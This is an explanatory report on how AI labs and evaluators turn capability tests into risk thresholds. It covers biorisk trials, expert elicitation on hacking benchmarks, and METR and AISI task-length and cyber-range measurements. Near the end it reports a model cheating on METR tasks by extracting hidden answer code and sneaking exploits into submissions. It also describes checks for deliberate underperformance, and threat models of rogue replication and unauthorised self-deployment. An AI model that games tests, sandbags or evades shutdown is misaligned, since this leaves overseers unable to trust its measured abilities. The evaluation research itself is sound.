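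Novices also have to get useful help from a model, which was harder in the laboratory. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and the people who used AI most did not do better at growing cells than those who used it less. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching. Participants who only write a plan may never discover that a model's advice was wrong, because they don't run the experiment and see it fail.

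These findings support using written plans to rule out a dangerous level of help from a model, but not to confirm it. A model that doesn't help people write better plans probably won't help them much in a laboratory, but one that greatly improves their plans may or may not. Written plans suited Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 because Anthropic used the trial only to find out whether it could rule out the danger.

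The laboratory trial could either overstate or understate what novices can do. It could overstate this because Hong and colleagues provided equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and because participants practised separate tasks instead of a complete project. It could understate it because an attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, with more determination and better AI. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

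The researchers published their results about six months after the last session, so developers can't rely on a trial like this to decide whether a new model is safe to release. But it could help calibrate faster tests. If the same people first wrote a plan and then worked in the laboratory, researchers could see how much of an improvement in plans carries over to practical work. Anthropic could then use data to justify a cutoff such as 2.8x.

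### CB-1 and CB-2

In 2026, Anthropic assesses chemical and biological risk against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. Like OpenAI's High level for biology, it covers help to people without expert training, so it is the threshold the Opus 4 trial addressed. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

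*Section 2*, a page in an outside author's online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic considered CB-1 "likely crossed" because the model could give specific, actionable information. Another page, *CB Threat Models*, reports that Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2. The model tended to propose over-complicated plans and could not distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

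Anthropic had also run a new trial, in which no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. This criterion improves on the 2025 ratio because it has no ceiling that depends on the control group, and a plan with a fatal mistake can't pass it. But it yields only a count of plans that pass, and a count of zero doesn't show whether the model's users came close.

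In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 was "still far from" its higher threshold, which then concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. A year later, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (June 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2, and introduced protective measures for both thresholds.

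The same post argues that many real decisions now fall between the two thresholds, where neither label is enough to determine what a company should do. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model removes for an attacker. This resembles Google's Tracked Capability Levels, though Google's tiers depend on the scale of harm. If the company listed the bottlenecks before testing, the proposed warning levels would give a coarse estimate of distance, such as two of five bottlenecks removed.

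Such levels would need tests that a company can repeat on each model, and few exist near CB-2. In September 2026, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic depended heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2, so Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all fall between CB-1 and CB-2. These labels don't show whether the gap to CB-2 narrowed from one model to the next.

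## Expert estimates tied to benchmark tasks

Anthropic did not show how it got from "significantly help" to the 2.8x and 5x thresholds it used for Claude Opus 4. Expert elicitation is a way to link a written threshold to test results publicly. The organisers describe what a model can do, ask experts how likely an attack would be to succeed with such a model, and publish the answers. Readers can then see what level of danger the experts associate with each test result and how much the experts disagree.

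The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same kind of procedure to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has applied it to cyberattacks, and the Forecasting Research Institute has applied it to biological risk.

### Five hacking tasks and one question

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's pilot. In its scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chances of succeeding at each of three stages, and the damage from a successful attack. The pilot covered only the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware,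 because that stage depends on coding, which several benchmarks measure.

Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that chance at 25% for a group without a language model. The experts in the pilot had to judge how much a model would raise it.

They did this with tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Each task has a *first solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. Models rarely solve a task with a long first solve time if they fail tasks with shorter ones, so Cybench works as a task ladder. SaferAI picked five tasks that involve attack skills, are relevant to malware and cover most of the range of first solve times. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating working malware if that task were the hardest its model could solve.

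The workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's answers and then estimate again. For each task, the procedure was:

1. Each expert read a description of the task and entered an estimate in a shared spreadsheet, with a short reason (7.5 minutes).
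2. The experts looked at each other's estimates and discussed them with a moderator (5 minutes).
3. Each expert entered a final estimate (2.5 minutes).
4. After the workshop, SaferAI averaged the final estimates and fitted a curve through the five results, with less weight on tasks where the experts disagreed more.

The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. One expert cut their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion, apparently because the others had caught a misreading.

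SaferAI reported that the models of early 2025 would raise the group's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. One of those models, OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve most tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. A model that could solve every task in Cybench would raise the chance to between 40% and 65%.

### Why the two groups disagreed

SaferAI had split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. It published every expert's final estimates, and they average out as follows:

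| Task | First solve time | What the solver has to do | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | Analyse a malicious script | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | Exploit a memory flaw in a program | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | Get past a filter on what users can type | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | Escape from a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% | 48% |
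| Frog WAF | 330 min | Get past a web application firewall | 72% | 38% | 58% |

On the fourth task, the three experts in group A gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in group B both gave 33%. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that capture-the-flag tasks were too self-contained, since real malware has to handle many connected problems at once, and that using a model well is a rare skill. On the fifth task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it was "representative of a real network environment".

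On the two hardest tasks, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth task, group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60% and averaged 52%, while group B's averaged about 34%. After discussion, the gap grew from 18 points to 25, whereas it shrank on the three easier tasks. The published range for a model that solves everything, 40% to 65%, falls between the two groups' averages for the fifth task and reflects a view that nobody in either group held.

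Testing models on more challenges like these would not settle the disagreement, since both groups accepted the same test result but differed on what it shows about real attacks. Murray and colleagues also conclude this, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as trials that directly measure how much a model helps people.

These estimates are fragile. SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two more left after the first hour, so only seven answered every question. SaferAI then excluded two experts who had misread the question, so the averages for the last three tasks include only five experts. The experts also saw the tasks in order of rising difficulty, and some said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Even so, the averages stayed flat between the second and third tasks, partly because one expert in group A considered the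 third task more tedious than creative, although its first solve time was three times as long.

The question was also vague. Experts asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. SaferAI noticed that the experts were making different assumptions when they answered.

### Turning the estimates into a cut score

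Suppose a developer sets its cyberattack threshold at the point where a model doubles the crime group's chance of succeeding at this stage, from 25% to 50%. Drawing straight lines between the averages in the table gives a cut score, expressed as the first solve time of the hardest task a model can solve.

| Chance of success that counts as the threshold | Cut score, group A | Cut score, everyone | Cut score, group B |
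|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 min | 40 min | 280 min |
| 50% | 190 min | 260 min | Not reached on Cybench |

With the 50% threshold, o1 at 32 minutes was well short of the line by everyone's estimates. With the 35% threshold, it was just short by everyone's estimates, already over by group A's, and far short by group B's. None of the published tests in the earlier cases gives outsiders this much information.

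The spread can also serve as a safety margin. A developer that wanted to allow for the possibility that group A was right would act at 190 minutes instead of 260. Without both sets of estimates, it would have to guess how large the margin should be.

But the experts estimated only how a test result converts to a chance of success, not whether a 35% or 50% chance counts as significant help. With all the experts' estimates, that choice moves the cut score by 220 minutes, nearly as much as the 255-minute gap between the two groups at 35%. The organisers gave the experts the 25% baseline, so an error in it would affect every estimate.

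The estimates also assume that the attackers have full use of the model. If safeguards keep four in five attacker groups from getting help, and the pooled figure for the hardest task applies to the rest, the average chance of success is 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 32%. Malware is also only one stage of the scenario. If nothing else changed, raising the chance of success at that stage from 25% to 58% would multiply expected harm by 2.3. Using group A's average instead of the pooled 58% gives 2.9, and using group B's gives 1.5.

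### Nine whole risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, SaferAI, December 2025) sets out a method for estimating every part of a scenario. The method combines types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible combinations, and selects a representative few. For each selected scenario, it first estimates what four quantities would be without AI: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts then re-estimate these quantities for about five levels of AI ability, each represented by a benchmark task.

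SaferAI fixed several weaknesses of the pilot. It now defines "the hardest task a model can solve" as one that the model solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing harder tasks. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They work over weeks instead of two hours, and a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

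An expert's estimates for a scenario may only make sense together, so pooling them across experts needs care. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 5% chance of success each, and another expects 10 attacks with a 50% chance. Both expect five successes, but combining the first expert's 100 attacks with the second's 50% would give 50. For each simulated outcome, SaferAI therefore picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's estimates. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

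In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven, they estimated that the AI of the time already raised total risk, and that a model able to solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

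Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine scenarios. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also varied more as the benchmark task got harder. The experts therefore disagreed most about the most capable models, which are nearest to a threshold.

To scale up the process, SaferAI also had a language model play the experts. The model wrote profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as an operator who simulates attacks on large companies, and SaferAI averaged the five answers. When the model answered the same questions on two different benchmarks, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, so they were consistent but not necessarily accurate. The simulated experts tended to predict less help from AI than the human experts did, and they were more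 certain, especially at high levels of AI ability. A developer that based its safety margin on the simulated experts would have the narrowest margin where the human experts were least sure.

SaferAI also tested its human reviewers by altering 3 of the 12 baseline probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to the three altered ones. This is encouraging for estimates of attacks without AI, where the expert has seen real cases, but it is weaker evidence about estimates of what a future model would add, because nobody has seen those cases yet.

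### Cybench after the pilot

The pilot's description of current models went out of date within months. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 60%.

A score of 60% means 24 of the 40 tasks. Fourteen tasks have first solve times of 32 minutes or less, and only four have longer times than Frog WAF, so the 24th-easiest task's time is between 32 minutes and Frog WAF's. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the tasks in order of difficulty, the pilot's experts would have estimated a crime group's chance of success with its help at about 33% to 58%. A narrower range would require knowing which tasks the model solved reliably, not just the percentage.

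The 60% score is from 2025, and models have become much better at cyberattacks since then. Scores rose from 20% to 60% in seven months, and the same pace on a log-odds scale would have brought a model to 95% by about July 2026. This extrapolates from only two scores, but Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it would be surprising if such a model still failed many Cybench tasks.

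If the best models now solve nearly everything in Cybench, the pilot's estimate for them is the 40% to 65% range. A stronger model next year would get the same estimate, because the scale that the experts judged in 2025 goes no higher. Under SaferAI's method, users should choose benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so Cybench would no longer qualify. The alternative in SaferAI's cyber report, BountyBench, has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find, and the best score on it in 2025 was 12.5%. Switching to a new benchmark would require new estimates from the experts.

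### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute tied experts' estimates to the harm itself. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, report a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on general questions. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

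Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

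This is a cut score that links a result on a particular test to a fivefold rise in the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A company that disagreed would have a specific number to dispute, the 1.5%.

Participants also estimated when AI would reach each level, and most experts expected dates between 2030 and 2040. The median date for matching the virologists was after 2030. Williams and colleagues then ran the test with virologists and found that models had already reached that level. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. If a developer had scheduled its safeguards by the median date, they would have been at least five years late. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

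Safeguards changed the estimates nearly as much as capabilities did. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A model could therefore be past a capability threshold while the risk stayed close to the baseline, and its distance from the threshold in test scores would not show this.

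Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) makes a similar conversion from a different starting point. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates before reading his.

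### Checking the experts

Experts in the 2025 survey expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but a second panel overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

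The 17 virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, although they knew the work best. The 30 superforecasters did better, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak to justify companies replacing virologists with forecasters. But it suggests that knowing a laboratory technique doesn't make someone good at predicting how quickly a beginner will learn it.

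The two errors push a distance estimate in opposite directions. An expert who predicts a test result for 2031 puts the threshold too far away if the result arrives in 2025, and one who expects a model to help novices far more than it does puts the threshold too close. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody could know that in advance, and a developer that corrected only one could make its estimate worse.

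The second panel's forecasts also give a rough check on how closely risk follows uplift. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeed, the forecasters raised their median risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. For a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, their estimate of the risk slightly more than doubled, whereas Anterola and colleagues' formula would give a fivefold increase if nothing else changed. Part of the difference may be that the forecasters were considering all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, which would hardly become more likely if AI helped novices.

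The first panel's answers imply a yearly risk of about 1.5% once a model matches the virologists. The second panel answered after a model had done so, but its median was only 0.3%, even though its question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about the test result. Experts asked to imagine a model that passes the test may also picture a much more dangerous model than the first one that does. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses it to assess a new model, describes the result as a measure of knowledge, not of ability to carry out an attack.

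The same report includes a newer test of work with human pathogens. The median expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field, while every model in the report's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. If experts had estimated the risk from a model that outscores their colleagues on a test like this, models would already have passed that point, and a new panel would have to choose a harder benchmark.

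Waiting to see what happens can't settle which risk estimate is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

The trial result surprised most of the forecasters but changed their risk estimates little. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together. They had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the agreement may come from people adjusting to the group, as the members of SaferAI's groups did.

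Estimates about cyberattacks are easier to test because cyberattacks are common. SaferAI plans to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. In one of its scenarios, it also predicts that once models can solve every task in BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. A rise would be hard to attribute to AI of a given ability, because models and attackers change at the same time. But if models solve the whole benchmark and no rise follows, that would be clear evidence against the estimate.

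## Task length as a measure of distance

SaferAI's experts judged models by Cybench's first solve times, which measure tasks by the minutes humans took to solve them. METR, a California non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, uses a similar scale to measure models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. These horizons have doubled at a fairly steady pace since 2019. A developer that knew the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous could therefore count the remaining doublings and convert them into months.

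### How METR fits a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR has no good human times. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure. Irregular reads its success-difficulty curve in much the same way.

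On METR's curve of success rate against task length, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, has an 80% chance of success at about 30 minutes and a 50% chance at 2 hours 42 minutes. Between those points the task length doubles 2.4 times and the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by about 0.57. If the curve keeps that slope, the model has a 29% chance of success on an 8-hour task, 16% on a 20-hour task and 10% on a 40-hour task.

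A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the task before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire could do in two hours.

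### The level METR compared it with

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025 and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. It also assessed whether GPT-5, or successors built from it in small steps, could bring about either of two situations that METR regards as precursors to an AI takeover. The first is AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without humans and evade attempts to shut them down. METR judged both very unlikely unless the trend changed dramatically.

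METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also addresses whether the measurement could mislead. It describes an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and a checklist of assurances that OpenAI filled in.

In November 2025, METR made the comparison for Codex-Max. It first confirmed that the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fitted the trend. It then resampled its data many times. Each resample gave one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and one plausible horizon for Codex-Max, which METR extended forward at that rate. METR also dated Codex-Max earlier than its release, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other ways of projecting the trend would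 stay under 20 hours, which it described as "below what we consider necessary for a model to pose catastrophic risks" through its two scenarios.

METR had two reasons for placing the dangerous level above 20 hours. In at least some areas, reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, so researchers who still check everything can't become ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would need close to full automation, and METR expected an agent with a 20-hour horizon to fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

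The other reason is that agents do worse in messy surroundings than on benchmarks. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR expected an agent to need much more reliability for rogue replication, because it would face fraud investigators and the police.

This is one of the few published distance estimates that give a number, a date and a reason. It depends on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, and METR warned that it could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute would break the trend.

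### Counting doublings to 40 hours

Showing that the dangerous level lies above 20 hours is enough to give six months' reassurance, but a schedule needs a definite mark. Take 40 hours, one working week, purely as an illustration. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes. From there to 40 hours is log2(2,400 / 214), or about 3.5 doublings, and to 20 hours it is 2.5. METR's doubling time depends on where the trend line starts:

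| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | GPT-5 to 20 hours | GPT-5 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 7 months | 10 months (June 2026) |
| 2023 | 131 days | 11 months | 15 months (November 2026) |
| 2019 | 196 days | 16 months | 22 months (June 2027) |

The new tasks changed the estimated distance even though the model stayed the same. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, or 4.1 doublings from 40 hours, so the new tasks brought the 40-hour mark two to four months closer. Estimates for the oldest models also fell, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which leaves 2.3 to 4.4 doublings.

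Later models improved at a pace near the faster end of the table. Wikipedia's *METR* article lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Half of the 3.5 doublings had taken six months, or about 104 days each. At that pace, a model would have reached 40 hours in early August 2026.

METR's worst case for April 2026 looks much less extreme in hindsight. Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of it in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, measured at least 16 hours. However, the projection covered only OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.2 measured 6 hours 34 minutes. METR also based the projection on its older tasks. If the new tasks had raised Codex-Max's measurement by as much as they raised GPT-5's, the worst case would have been about 21 hours, just over the limit METR had found reassuring.

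### Too few long tasks

When METR put Mythos Preview on its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks were already near their limit at the time of the Codex-Max report, for which METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR suspected of being faulty. The tasks could therefore barely have measured a model at METR's own worst case, and could not have measured one at 20 hours.

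Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured how long humans take on only five of them. The rest have estimated times, so task lengths at the top of the scale are mostly expert judgement.

The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and changed those of older models less. In a post that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors had already complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

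Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times are a very small and biased sample. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because an experienced employee would know more about the work than its contractors did. A constant error of this kind does little harm to the trend, but it makes distances read from METR's chart unreliable. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time the same. The distance to a fixed mark of 40 hours would then grow by one doubling, or three to six months.

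### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a horizon at all, because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. It published three estimates from the same data:

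| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Distance to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 doublings short |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.8 doublings past |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | More than 2.7 doublings past |

At METR's doubling times, 1.8 doublings take between five months and a year. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raised Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, or half a doubling. It raised Sol's by more than four and a half doublings.

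Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a flaw, and the right choice depends on the threshold. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. That makes no sense if the threshold concerns automated research, but it makes more sense if the threshold concerns hacking, where finding an unintended way in is the skill in question.

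METR called none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The horizon had been a major part of the argument in 2025, but it did not decide the question this time. OpenAI had the right to approve the text, though METR reported that it had changed no conclusions as a result.

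METR's wider assessments have not replaced task length with another number. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes in words that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not make them highly robust. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers supply evidence on their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up their progress.

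### Cyber horizons and the token budget

The UK's AISI applies the same method to hacking tasks but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, which gives much shorter horizons. On METR's tasks, Codex-Max's 50% horizon was more than five times as long as its 80% horizon, so hours on AISI's scale are not interchangeable with hours on METR's main scale.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above even that faster trend. Three doublings would take two years at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate.

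AISI has also run out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in this set take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI could calculate horizons for these models only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, success rates were too high to fit a curve.

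AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate. Newer models gain more from a higher cap than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

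Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. METR gave Codex-Max a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest METR had used up to then. That was ample for a model with a horizon under three hours, but testing whether a model has reached 40 hours might take billions of tokens per attempt. With a smaller budget, a tester could mistake running out of tokens for a lack of ability.

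### Sixteen steps, then all 32

AISI also measures distance in steps. Its 32-step simulated break-in, The Last Ones, runs from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, and 22 for Mythos Preview, which was announced two months later. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version had completed it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10, one more than Anterola and colleagues recorded for that model.

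The results suggest that the 32 steps are not equally hard, so completing 16 of them may not put a model halfway to a complete attack. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed on each step 95.4% of the time and finish about 22% of its runs. Ten runs by such a model would include at least one complete attack 92% of the time. Opus 4.6 had none in its ten runs, so the hard steps probably come in clusters.

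Mythos Preview's average suggests the same thing. The model's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, hardly better than Opus 4.6. The new model seems to have either stalled where the old one did or finished. Ten runs per model is weak evidence, but this pattern would explain how models could go from completing half the steps to completing all of them in two months. A tester could learn more from the step where most runs stop than from the average.

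Converting steps into hours would not make the scale even. At an average of 37.5 minutes a step (20 hours over 32 steps), Opus 4.6 would be at 10 hours, but a model may fail a step that takes a person ten minutes and easily complete one that takes three hours. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, covers an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed before getting past the ordinary office network, so its score did not measure its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

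The token budget matters here too. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that all of the models were well short of completing it.

### From hours and steps to a written threshold

Equal steps on METR's scale mean that models take as long to go from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks as from one-hour to two-hour tasks. The record supports this claim about the pace of progress fairly well, but each doubling doesn't necessarily add the same amount of danger. METR's own argument about automated research depends on whether people still have to check the work, which depends more on reliability than on task length. A time horizon at 99% success would be more relevant, but METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

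Task length also suits some thresholds better than others. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, which makes the horizon a natural unit for a threshold about AI working alone. It suits the thresholds for weapons, and Google's for cyberattacks, less well because they are about AI helping people. A person can break a 40-hour project into one-hour pieces, hand them to a model and check each result, so a model with a horizon of a few hours may already help a great deal.

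AISI's simulated networks are closer to the harm that cyber thresholds describe, but still some way from it. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is building simulations with active defences. Nobody has published how many steps of The Last Ones, with or without defenders, would correspond to Google's critical level. AISI writes that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

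Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it was released. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the threshold is far off, because safeguards, better defences or a shortage of capable attackers could explain it as well as a misleading benchmark could. But it does count against assuming that a model has crossed the threshold because it completed a simulation.

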